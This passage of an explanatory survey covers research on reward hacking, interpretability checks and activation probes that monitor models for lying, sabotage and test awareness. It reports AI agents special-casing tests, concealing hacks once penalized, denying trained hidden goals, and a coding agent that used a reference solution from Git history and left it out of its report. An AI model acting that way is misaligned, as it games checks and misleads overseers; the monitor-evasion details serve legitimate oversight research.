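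Rewards for intermediate steps address a different loss of information, which is that a reward based only on the final result can be the same for a lucky guess as for careful work. An agent might instead earn points for reproducing the bug and then for locating its cause. But it may collect these points and never finish the task, as the racing boat did with its bonus items. If a real fix earns 1 point and each extra test earns 0.1, the agent earns more by running eleven pointless tests than by fixing the bug.

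It also matters which steps earn points. Actions in the log, such as running the failing program, actually happened, whereas the agent can change what it writes about its reasoning without changing its behavior. Google's accident is a warning about how training that rewards such text can affect it.

### Discounting doubtful scores

A reward model is more likely to be wrong about behavior unlike anything in its training data. Developers can have several reward models score the same result and lower the score when they disagree. For example, they might use

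$$s' = \text{average score} - k \times \text{spread}$$

where the spread measures the disagreement and *k* sets how cautious the developers want to be. If the models disagree about special-casing by 0.3, agree about everything else, and *k* is 1, the discounted scores are the same as under the rubric, and so is the improvement to 0.81.

The method depends on the reward models disagreeing more about special-casing than about real fixes. Five reward models trained on the same visible tests will all give special-casing a 1, so their scores will have no spread. The discount may even fall on real fixes instead. Real fixes are rarer than special-casing in the example, so the reward models were trained on fewer of them and may disagree about them more. Suppose the discount lowers the score of the real fix by 0.3 and leaves special-casing unchanged. At β = 0.1, the agent then special-cases the tests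 96% of the time, and the true value falls to 0.03, compared with 0.21 without any discount.

Developers therefore need to calibrate how much they discount the score. They could have experts establish the true value of a sample of results, measure how much the score exaggerates, and set the discount accordingly. Subtracting the same amount from every score would have no effect, because it cancels out in the formula for *p*. The deduction has to be larger for the kinds of behavior that the score exaggerates most. It also has to be updated during training, because the average score exceeds the average true value by 0.04 before training and by 0.78 at β = 0.1. A sample from the untrained agent would therefore make the trained agent's scores look far more accurate than they are.

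A simpler form of conservatism is to train less. If the developers in the example regularly sampled the true value, they could notice that it peaks at β = 0.4 and stop there. They would forgo higher scores and keep an agent with a true value of 0.35, which is better than 0.21 but still far below what a better score would allow.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty proxy instead of discounting it. Under the paper's assumptions, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies: a fixed reference policy and the policy that is best according to the repaired reward. This protects against the worst outcome in the example, where training leaves the agent below its starting point of 0.26. However, the guarantee doesn't cover any policies between those two, and it doesn't show that the trained policy is close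 to the best one available.

### Detecting reward hacking

Detection methods do not change the reward but search the record of a run for reward hacking. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o was very effective as a monitor for reward hacking by a more advanced model during training. The monitor did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

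Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, measured how much depends on the reasoning. They trained a small network on a laptop to recognize hacks in records of agents working at a command line, and compared it with published results for large language models as judges. In the table, AUC is the chance that a detector finds a random hack more suspicious than a random honest run, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the share of hacks caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest runs:

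| Detector | AUC | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, reasoning visible | 0.95 | 83% |
| Same network, reasoning removed | 0.62 | 9% |
| Small network trained without reasoning | 0.76 | 23% |
| Large models as judges, reasoning visible | 0.95 | 62% |
| Large models as judges, reasoning removed | 0.92 | 44% |

The large judges scored a somewhat different set of runs, so small differences between the two kinds of detector mean little. Belenky and colleagues estimate that their network costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run as the judges. But it relies heavily on what the agent writes, and the agents in this dataset wrote unusually revealing things because researchers had told them to cheat. Another model later rewrote the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, but about a third of the rewritten records still referred to that instruction, and Belenky and colleagues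 dropped them. An agent that learns to cheat on its own and doesn't write about it might look more like the rows without reasoning.

An alarm is also less likely to be correct when cheating is rare. If the small network worked equally well on Gray Swan's tasks, about 95% of its alarms would be correct for an agent that cheats as often as Grok 4.7, but only about 12% for one that cheats as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra.

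Using an effective detector to penalize hacks can improve the agent but make the detector unreliable. Suppose that in the bug example the detector catches seven-eighths of special-casing, and developers give those cases a score of 0. The remaining special-casing, 1% of the original probability, is concealed and still scores 1. At β = 0.1, the true value rises from 0.21 to 0.66, and special-casing falls from 78% to 31% of responses. But nearly all of that 31% is now concealed, so the detector catches almost none of it. Google's run had a worse result, with signs of hacking increasing overall. Developers who want to keep a reliable measure of hacking need at least one detector that has no influence on training.

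Such a detector could also give early warning. Beigi and colleagues stopped their training at various points and showed the model a fixed set of solutions, some honest and some hacked. They asked whether each one solved the problem, and whether and why the tests would accept it. Two other models graded the answers. The model became good at these questions before it started hacking often, and versions that answered well but rarely hacked tended to hack a lot later.

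The researchers then replaced the incomplete tests with the complete ones partway through training. Visible hacking subsided, but the model could still explain how to fool the incomplete tests. When the researchers brought back the incomplete tests, hacking quickly returned.

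## When is a simple account of a network true of the network?

Two networks can earn the same reward by different methods, so researchers also look inside a network to find out which one it uses. They usually describe the method as a short procedure with a few named steps. This account omits nearly everything that happens in the network, and it can be false even if the procedure always gives the same answers as the network.

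Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, created a small example of the problem. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to answer "true" or "false" after reading six symbols. The right answer depends on three facts: *o*<sub>1</sub>, that the third symbol differs from the fifth; *o*<sub>2</sub>, that the first differs from the sixth; and *o*<sub>3</sub>, that the second matches the fourth. The formula is

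$$(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$$

But "(*o*<sub>1</sub> or *o*<sub>3</sub>) and (*o*<sub>2</sub> or *o*<sub>3</sub>)" gives the same answer in every case. The model was right on 99.7% of test examples, and more examples could not show which formula it follows.

### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction tests an account by intervening inside the network. The account must be a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. One such account might be that the network first calculates *o*<sub>4</sub>, which is true when *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub> are both true, and then answers "*o*<sub>4</sub> or *o*<sub>3</sub>". An alignment assigns each variable to a part of the network.

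Researchers then perform interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the source, and record the values in the part assigned to *o*<sub>4</sub>. Then they run it on another input, called the base, but replace that part's values with the recorded ones. Suppose that in the base, *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub> are true and *o*<sub>3</sub> is false, so the normal answer is "true". In the source, all three are false. According to the account, the swap should change the answer to "false". If the output is still "true", either the account or the alignment is wrong.

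Let *H* be the account, *L* the network, *b* the base and *s* the source. For a variable *X*, let π<sub>X</sub> be the part of the network assigned to it. The condition for causal abstraction is

$$\tau\big(L_{\pi_X \leftarrow \pi_X(s)}(b)\big) = H_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)$$

On the left, the network processes the base with the source's values in π<sub>X</sub>, and τ translates the result into the account's terms. On the right, the account processes the base with *X* set to its value in the source. This alignment has to give matching results when someone intervenes, whereas a refinement map has to do so when a circuit takes a step.

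Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the simple account and the network agree. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction relative to a set of input pairs, so even a perfect score covers only the pairs in that set. The score also doesn't require a full translation, because researchers need to specify only how to make the swap, not how to read a variable's value from the network (*PLOT*, 2026).

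### Distributed alignment search

A network rarely stores a variable in a single neuron. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1 on the base and 0 and 2 on the source, and the network stores *o*<sub>4</sub> in their sum and something else in their difference. Copying either neuron's value from the source to the base would change both the sum and the difference. To change only *o*<sub>4</sub>, researchers have to set the sum to the source's value, 2, and keep the base's difference, which is also 2. The two neurons then have the values 2 and 0.

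Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which combinations of a layer's values to swap. It rotates the layer's axes by multiplying the values by an orthogonal matrix, swaps a few of the new coordinates, and rotates back. Training adjusts only the matrix, not the network, so that the network's answers after swaps match the account's predictions as often as possible. Because this training raises interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), researchers measure IIA on held-out pairs.

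### What a middling score can reveal

Li and colleagues started with a deliberately oversimplified account whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a place in the seventh of the model's twelve layers where this account had an IIA of about 0.78, which is above chance but not high enough to conclude that the place holds the answer.

They then tested pairs of inputs, linking two inputs if swaps in both directions gave the predicted result, and searched for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. They found two such groups, one where *o*<sub>4</sub> was false and one where it was true. Swaps within each group nearly always matched the account, but swaps between the groups often did not.

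This is the pattern to expect if the place holds *o*<sub>3</sub> and not the final answer. After a swap, the network would combine the base's *o*<sub>4</sub> with the source's *o*<sub>3</sub>, while the account predicts the source's answer:

| *o*<sub>4</sub> in the base | *o*<sub>4</sub> in the source | Network's answer | Account's prediction | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Source's *o*<sub>3</sub> | Source's *o*<sub>3</sub> | Always |
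| True | True | True | True | Always |
| False | True | Source's *o*<sub>3</sub> | True | Only if the source's *o*<sub>3</sub> is true |
| True | False | True | Source's *o*<sub>3</sub> | Only if the source's *o*<sub>3</sub> is true |

Each of the three facts was true in half the examples, so three-eighths of random pairs have different values of *o*<sub>4</sub>, and half of those fail. That gives an IIA of 0.81, close to the measured 0.78.

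When *o*<sub>4</sub> is false, the right answer is *o*<sub>3</sub>, so a place that holds *o*<sub>3</sub> can be mistaken for one that holds the answer. When *o*<sub>4</sub> is true in both inputs, the swaps succeed only because the answer is "true" regardless. The account is informative only where *o*<sub>4</sub> is false, and we can tell from the boundary between the groups that *o*<sub>4</sub> is the missing variable.

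Li and colleagues added *o*<sub>4</sub> to the account and repeated the process. With DAS, they found one place that matched *o*<sub>4</sub> almost perfectly and an earlier one that matched it only partly. Grouping the inputs at the earlier place revealed *o*<sub>1</sub>. The completed account showed that the model follows "(*o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub>) or *o*<sub>3</sub>" rather than the equivalent formula. Like counterexample-guided refinement in chip design, the method uses failures to determine which distinction to add.

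The groups can also indicate whether an account applies to a new input. In another experiment, a larger model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The account was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. This mostly held for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in between. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal features to recognize inputs where the account holds. On the new inputs it selected, IIA was 98%. The new inputs were of the same kind as the earlier ones, so the classifier might not work on other kinds of questions.

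A high score within a group can also mean very little. In a search for where Llama-3.1-8B stores a city's language, IIA was only 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities. Replacing "English" with "English" should leave the answer unchanged, so success there is weak evidence that the place holds the city's language.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment can use any reversible function of a layer's values. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

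1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal values.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of internal values that produces it.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, the alignment itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. No layer loses information, so the alignment can recover the whole input from a layer's values and calculate any variable the algorithm uses. It can then set internal values that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, because every answer is reachable from every layer. In the divisor example, a map that computed the greatest common divisor itself would have let a faulty circuit pass in much the same way.

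These conditions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost certainly lose no information when their weights are random, apart from rounding. The condition about reachable answers can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, as in ordinary IIA tests.

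They then tried to learn such alignments for the Pythia language models. The task was to complete a sentence with the recipient's name. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right completion is "Juana". The account's one intermediate variable recorded which person was the giver. With a flexible nonlinear alignment, the account reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. These models don't meet the theorem's last condition.

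The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible alignment had a nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage, including before training. A researcher who saw only this score would have concluded that the model used the algorithm long before it could solve the task.

The theorem shows that a matching alignment exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A good score on new sentences that reuse the training names is therefore poor evidence that an account will hold for other names.

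### What linear alignments assume

The proof does not work if researchers allow only linear alignments, as in DAS. In the Pythia experiment, the IIA of a linear alignment rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as expected if it reflected what the model had learned. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses linear alignments partly because of the theorem.

The restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts in linear combinations of their internal values. There is evidence that some concepts are exceptions. A low score with a linear alignment can therefore mean that the account is false, or that it is true but the network stores the variable nonlinearly. Allowing nonlinear alignments would remove this ambiguity but make a high score less informative. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these two problems,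 and recommend linear alignments when there is independent reason to think the relevant concepts are linear.

The choice of alignment also affects claims about where a network calculates something. A small network in the same study had to decide whether the inputs were equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both. With linear alignments, the scores for two accounts fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers, but with nonlinear alignments the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. Linear alignments aren't entirely reliable either, since on Pythia their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

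### Several accounts of one network

More than one account can fit a network even without contrived alignments. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that one algorithm can match several circuits (subsets of a network's parts that produce some behavior), and one circuit can match several algorithms. They consider a successful alignment necessary but not sufficient to show that the network runs the algorithm.

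Their own method tests whether two networks work the same way without describing how either works. It changes parts of one network that don't affect its behavior on the task, to make a variant that should work the same way. It then checks whether the original's internal values resemble the variant's more than they resemble the other network's. The score is 0 if the variant is always the closer match and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the other network is then as similar to the original as a variant would be.

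Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 networks that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The networks used six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks that used the same method scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On sentences about giving things to people, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

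Such a test could let researchers study a small model and apply their account of it to a large one. For example, Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to complete these sentences in the same way. But any error in the account of the small model will carry over to the large one. The test also depends on knowing which parts of each network don't matter.

### Parts that the account omits

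An account usually covers only a few parts of a network, on the assumption that the rest are irrelevant. IIA doesn't test that assumption. Suppose that, according to an account, a network answers "true" exactly when a switch *A* is on, but the network actually answers "true" when *A* differs from another switch, *B*. If *B* is off in all the test inputs, every swap of *A* will match the account. The account will be wrong for every input where *B* is on.

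Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, measured how often such errors escape detection. They assembled ten kinds of systems with known correct explanations, such as a simulated gas and the MOS 6502, an old processor whose transistors they could compare with its instruction set. They created false explanations and tested more than thirty ways of scoring them. In six experiments designed to expose subtle faults, IIA detected the faults in only two.

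The proposed measure, Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six faults. It averages the difference between the account's prediction and the system's result, translated into the account's terms, over many random interventions. These can change several variables at once. Some also put random values into the parts that the account omits, which shouldn't change the outcome if those parts are irrelevant. Versions of the measure without this check missed two of the six faults.

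Thirty interventions were enough to expose most of the false accounts, but rare errors take more. In one experiment, the researchers built transformers that rank the symbols in a sequence, and tested an account that was wrong only when the first symbol was the smallest. This happens less often in longer sequences, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the sequence length. In general, exposing an account that is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases takes on the order of 1/*p* interventions, regardless of the network's size.

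Méloux and colleagues chose the faults and the systems, so their measure's perfect result may not carry over to explanations of large language models. They also acknowledge that the measure can't rule out an alignment contrived to pass it. Their study still provides good evidence that a false account can have a high IIA.

### How the choice of interventions changes the score

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats a score like IIA as an estimate of an average over the inputs that might occur and the interventions researchers might make. Anyone who reports a score should specify both.

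Asiaee took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and simplified one of its layers from 512 units to 256 in several ways. Each simplified network served as an account of the original. In each test, every remaining unit had a fixed chance of receiving its value from another image. These are the estimated shares of tests in which the simplified and original networks agreed:

| How the layer was simplified | 50% chance of a swap | 10% chance of a swap |
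|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activity varies most | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Keep units at random | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The accounts and the network are the same in both columns. With the milder swaps, even a random choice of units looks like a good account, so a high score there may show mainly that the test is easy.

The method also puts confidence bounds on the score. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop once the score looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic, so Asiaee uses bounds that stay valid however often someone checks. For the best account in the table, 64 mild tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 0.90 with 95% confidence. No account reached that standard with the more severe swaps.

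Such a certificate applies to new inputs only if they come from the same source as the tested ones. Asiaee also states that the certificate covers the accuracy of the estimate, not whether the account captures the network's actual causal structure.

### Fifty networks and a misleading color

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an account can fail when the inputs change slightly. The networks in the paper take three handwritten digits in red or green ink as input, and a digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. If the first digit is small, the network has to classify the second as small or large. If the first digit is large, it has to classify the third instead.

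An auditor sees only images in which large digits are red and small ones are green. On these images, a network that identifies digits by color gives the same answers as one that identifies them by shape. For example, in an image with a red 7, a green 2 and a red 9, the 7 selects the 9, so both networks answer "large". If someone recolors the 7 green, the network that uses shape still answers "large", but the one that uses color selects the 2 and answers "small".

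The intended account is that the network goes by shape. For each of 50 networks, Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this account on edits that made at most two changes, each of which recolored a digit or replaced it with one of the other size:

| Networks | Accuracy on images like the auditor's | Edits the intended account mispredicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trained with ink always matching size | 100.0% | 52% |
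| 5 trained with ink matching 99% of the time | 99.7% | 6% |
| 10 trained with ink matching 90% or 50% of the time | 98.6% | 1% |
| 20 trained to use ink, shape or a mixture | 99.0% | 33% |
| 10 with a hidden second route for the first digit | 100.0% | 52% |

The intended account did worst on networks with perfect accuracy, because ink never caused them to make an error on the images the auditor saw. More images of the same kind would not help. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any account an auditor picks from such images will mispredict at least 36% of the edits for some network that fits the same evidence.

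More varied training images make a network's behavior easier to predict. Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 images with matching ink disagreed with the intended rule on half of all single edits. When one digit in ten had the other color, the disagreement fell to 3%. Behavior is also easier to predict when the edits are smaller. In a version with continuous shades, the intended account mispredicted 32% of edits for the networks that went by color, but only 6% when the limit on edit size was halved.

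The auditor can do much better by choosing which edits to run. There are 64 candidate accounts, because each of the three digits could matter through its shape, its ink, both together or either one. The auditor finds an edit for which the remaining candidates give different predictions, runs it, and discards every candidate whose prediction was wrong. The process stops when the remaining candidates give the same prediction for every edit within the limit. When each edit could make up to two changes, running six edits was always enough. If the true account is among the 64 candidates, those that remain must predict the network correctly on every edit within the limit, including untested ones. This held in all 53,496 runs where the true account was among the candidates.

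The guarantee fails if the true account is missing from the list. In the ten networks with a hidden route, one internal unit correctly encodes the size of the first digit, but the network's output doesn't depend on this unit and instead comes from a separate route based on ink. In all 64 candidate accounts, the unit affects the output. When the auditor could also change internal units, the candidates still ended up agreeing, and every resulting certificate for up to two changes was wrong. The method runs only tests on which the candidates disagree, so it never checked whether the unit affects the output.

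Twenty additional random interventions exposed 93% of these false certificates, but an account that is wrong about only 5% of interventions has a 36% chance of passing twenty such tests. The networks in this study were unusually easy to audit because each had one known unit for each digit. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the variables with a method such as DAS, and the guarantee would also depend on the alignment between those variables and the network.

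## What can monitors that read a model's internals establish?

A monitor that reads a model's internal values, or activations, needs only a pattern that appears when the model does a particular thing, such as lie. It can work without an account of how the whole network works. Researchers name the pattern, and the overseer sees that name instead of thousands of numbers.

A signal read from a model's internals may predict the right label on test data without tracking the concept it is named after. Suppose a probe named "lying" catches every lie in a test, but every lie followed an instruction to deceive. The probe may have learned to detect the instruction, in which case it would miss a lie told without one. Even if a signal does track the concept, the model may not use that information when it acts.

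### From activations to an alarm

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total would be 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. This would set off an alarm at a threshold of 80% but not at 90%.

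Engineers often set the threshold at a level that few honest examples exceed, for instance 1%. The false-alarm rate is then 1% on similar text but may be much higher on other text.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a list of features *f*, most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. A common training objective is to minimize

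$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt version and λ sets the price of using features. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is most active and name it after what those texts have in common. The name is therefore a hypothesis.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) combines the two methods. It trains sparse autoencoders on activations from two variants of a model, one of which learned from examples of reward hacking. A classifier then uses the autoencoders' features to estimate whether a text contains a hack. Such a classifier could learn to recognize the variant instead of the hacking, so a good test would include honest and hacked work from the same variant.

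### Detecting new kinds of lies

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether detectors that work on one kind of lie also work on another. They compared four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities a model gives to possible replies, and a language-model judge that reads the model's written reasoning. They first prompted 31 models to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

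The researchers then trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. Some act on a belief that the user is female. One of these used feminine forms for the speaker when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. On the 13 models, the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The judge that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

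A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the claim by reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most earlier test models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting, so earlier studies may have mislabeled their statements as lies. Establishing what a model believes is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test lie detectors only on lies that some other method can already expose.

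A probe's detection rate also depends on the threshold for flagging a response. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes in 2025 on honest and deceptive instructions and on role-playing, then tested them on cases such as concealed insider trading. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

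Larger probes with more training data do much better. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should be able to identify as false. Most of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token in the final exchange, while an ordinary linear probe reads one layer at one token.

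The researchers tested the probes on agents that pursued a secret task alongside an ordinary one. On one benchmark, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On another, the AUCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The agents had been told to do the secret task, so a probe might detect that instruction instead of the sabotage. The scoring partly guards against this, because the researchers counted the steps an agent took before starting the secret task as innocent, even though the instruction was already present.

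Another test used two models that both deny having a certain goal, although one of them has it. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, which left a text monitor no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. It also worked in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to how they had built and trained their probes.

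Only 5.5% of the training conversations contain written reasoning, and most of the situations are artificial. The probes also target false statements and are not meant to catch true but misleading ones, so they could miss an agent's report that leaves out an important action.

### When lies are rare

An alarm for lying, like one for reward hacking, is less likely to be correct when the behavior is rare. Let *r* be the share of statements that are lies, *t* the share of lies the probe catches, and *f* the share of honest statements it flags. Then

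$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rt}{rt + (1 - r)f}$$

If one denial in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 denials will include 100 lies. At a 94% detection rate, the probe will catch 94 of them. At a 3% false alarm rate, it will also flag 2,997 of the 99,900 honest denials, so only about 3% of its alarms will be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one honest denial in 1,000.

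False alarms become more likely when a probe checks every step of a long run. If the probe flags 1% of honest steps and its errors are independent, an honest run of 59 steps has a 45% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

Even if only 3% of a detector's alarms are correct, they can help an overseer decide which transcripts to read, because a flagged transcript is thirty times as likely as an average one to contain a lie. Cooney and colleagues call this kind of use the weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance it does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for the methods they tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results are a large improvement, but a 3% false-alarm rate is still too high to support such claims when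 lies are rare.

### Concepts and correlates

A probe can pass a demanding transfer test for the wrong reason. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as national capitals, and tested it on lies about science or history. Its AUC on the new subjects was a perfect 1.0 in some layers. But the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template of the responses rather than anything about deception.

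A probe can rank true and false statements backwards when they differ in kind from its training examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes had an AUC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. That is well below chance, so the probe usually ranked a false statement as more truthful than a true one.

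Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, have a similar problem. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.83 for six probes. The one chosen for further experiments scored 0.816, while classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its number of special characters scored below 0.6, so neither feature alone explains the probe's performance. But test questions also tend to share a format, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes stopped working when researchers gave one kind of prompt the format of another. A probe that depends on format could give a false alarm whenever an ordinary user pastes in a homework question.

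Matched prompts reduce this risk. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in topic, length and style. One prompt in each pair presents a task as an ordinary request, and the other presents it as a test. The probe could still be responding to words about testing, whether or not the model treats its situation as a test.

### A reference solution in the Git history

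Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes how the company used such tools on a real training process. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, and a Claude-based system and human reviewers examined the most suspicious ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems found this way, but never used the probe scores directly as a training signal.

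To investigate further, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but expresses the activations as a short phrase instead of a list of features. Anthropic calls the part that writes the phrase an activation verbalizer.

In one transcript, a coding agent was working on a project whose Git history, the record of past changes to the code, contained the finished reference solution. Nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The available records gave increasingly detailed pictures of what happened:

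| Record | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Final report to the user | A clean result, with no mention of the Git history or the reference solution |
| Written reasoning | Recognition that the task was graded, and a decision to use the reference, justified as ordinary engineering |
| Decoded activations | A description of reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader |

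The agent's written reasoning already showed that it had used the reference. The decoded activations added evidence about motive, because they suggested that the agent internally represented its justification as a rationalization. This claim about motive has the weakest support of any in the table. Anthropic warns that the decodings can be hallucinated, and that on their own they show only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is acting on them. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?*, an essay from a chip-verification perspective, classifies the case as local reward hacking with concealment rather than strategic deception that persists across tasks.

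A probe named "feeling bored" raised the alarm that led reviewers to this transcript. The problem it flagged was real but had no obvious connection to the probe's name.

### Checking descriptions of activations

Descriptions in words are easier to read than lists of features, but harder to validate. In another transcript, a writer sent the model furious, profane messages about drafting errors. In its visible reasoning, the model called the criticism legitimate, but the decodings described the user as manipulative and abusive, words that appear nowhere in the conversation. The model may have represented the user that way, but someone who read only the messages might have described the user in the same terms.

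This is the same problem as the diamond and the two reporters. A verbalizer might translate what the activations represent, or it might use them to infer what is happening in the conversation and write what a reader would expect. Hollinsworth and colleagues' test with identical denials suggests a way to distinguish the two. Researchers could decode the activations of two models that give the same denial for different reasons. If the verbalizer inferred its descriptions from the text alone, they would be the same for both models. But a verbalizer that passed this test might still fail on facts that researchers had not planted.

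Anthropic compared two measures of grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model represents its work as something that will be graded. One measure came from decoding activations at 50 random tokens per transcript, and the other from directions built from matched prompts that did or didn't mention grading. Transcripts that looked grader-aware by one method tended to score higher on the other. Sparse autoencoders did not reveal grader awareness at all. Anthropic suspects that they either lacked the right features or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate, so their failure to detect it was not evidence that the awareness was absent.

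To test whether the model used this information, Anthropic intervened on it, much as tests of causal abstraction do, by suppressing the grader-awareness directions while an earlier variant of the model worked on coding tasks. The variant became less likely to flag small decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions, and its reward fell. This is good evidence that grader awareness affected the model's behavior, though mainly how it presented its work rather than the solutions themselves.

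### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness matters because overseers use tests as a model of real use. If an AI agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, good results may not carry over.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers pre-release tests of models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

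When a model shows suspicion that it is in a test in 96% of runs, it is hard to measure the effect of that suspicion by comparing runs with and without it. In 100 runs, only about four would show none, and those four might differ from the others in many ways. The 96% figure also doesn't show that the model was sure it was in a test or that the suspicion changed what it did.

Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure. According to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a judge model rated how strongly signs of awareness in the activations were connected to a concrete choice by the audited model. The rating was high enough to indicate a connection in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which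 direction. A judge model's rating is weaker evidence that awareness shaped a choice than an experiment that removes the awareness. Anthropic ran such experiments on the earlier Mythos 5 and reports that the changes in behavior were generally limited.

### Written reasoning as evidence

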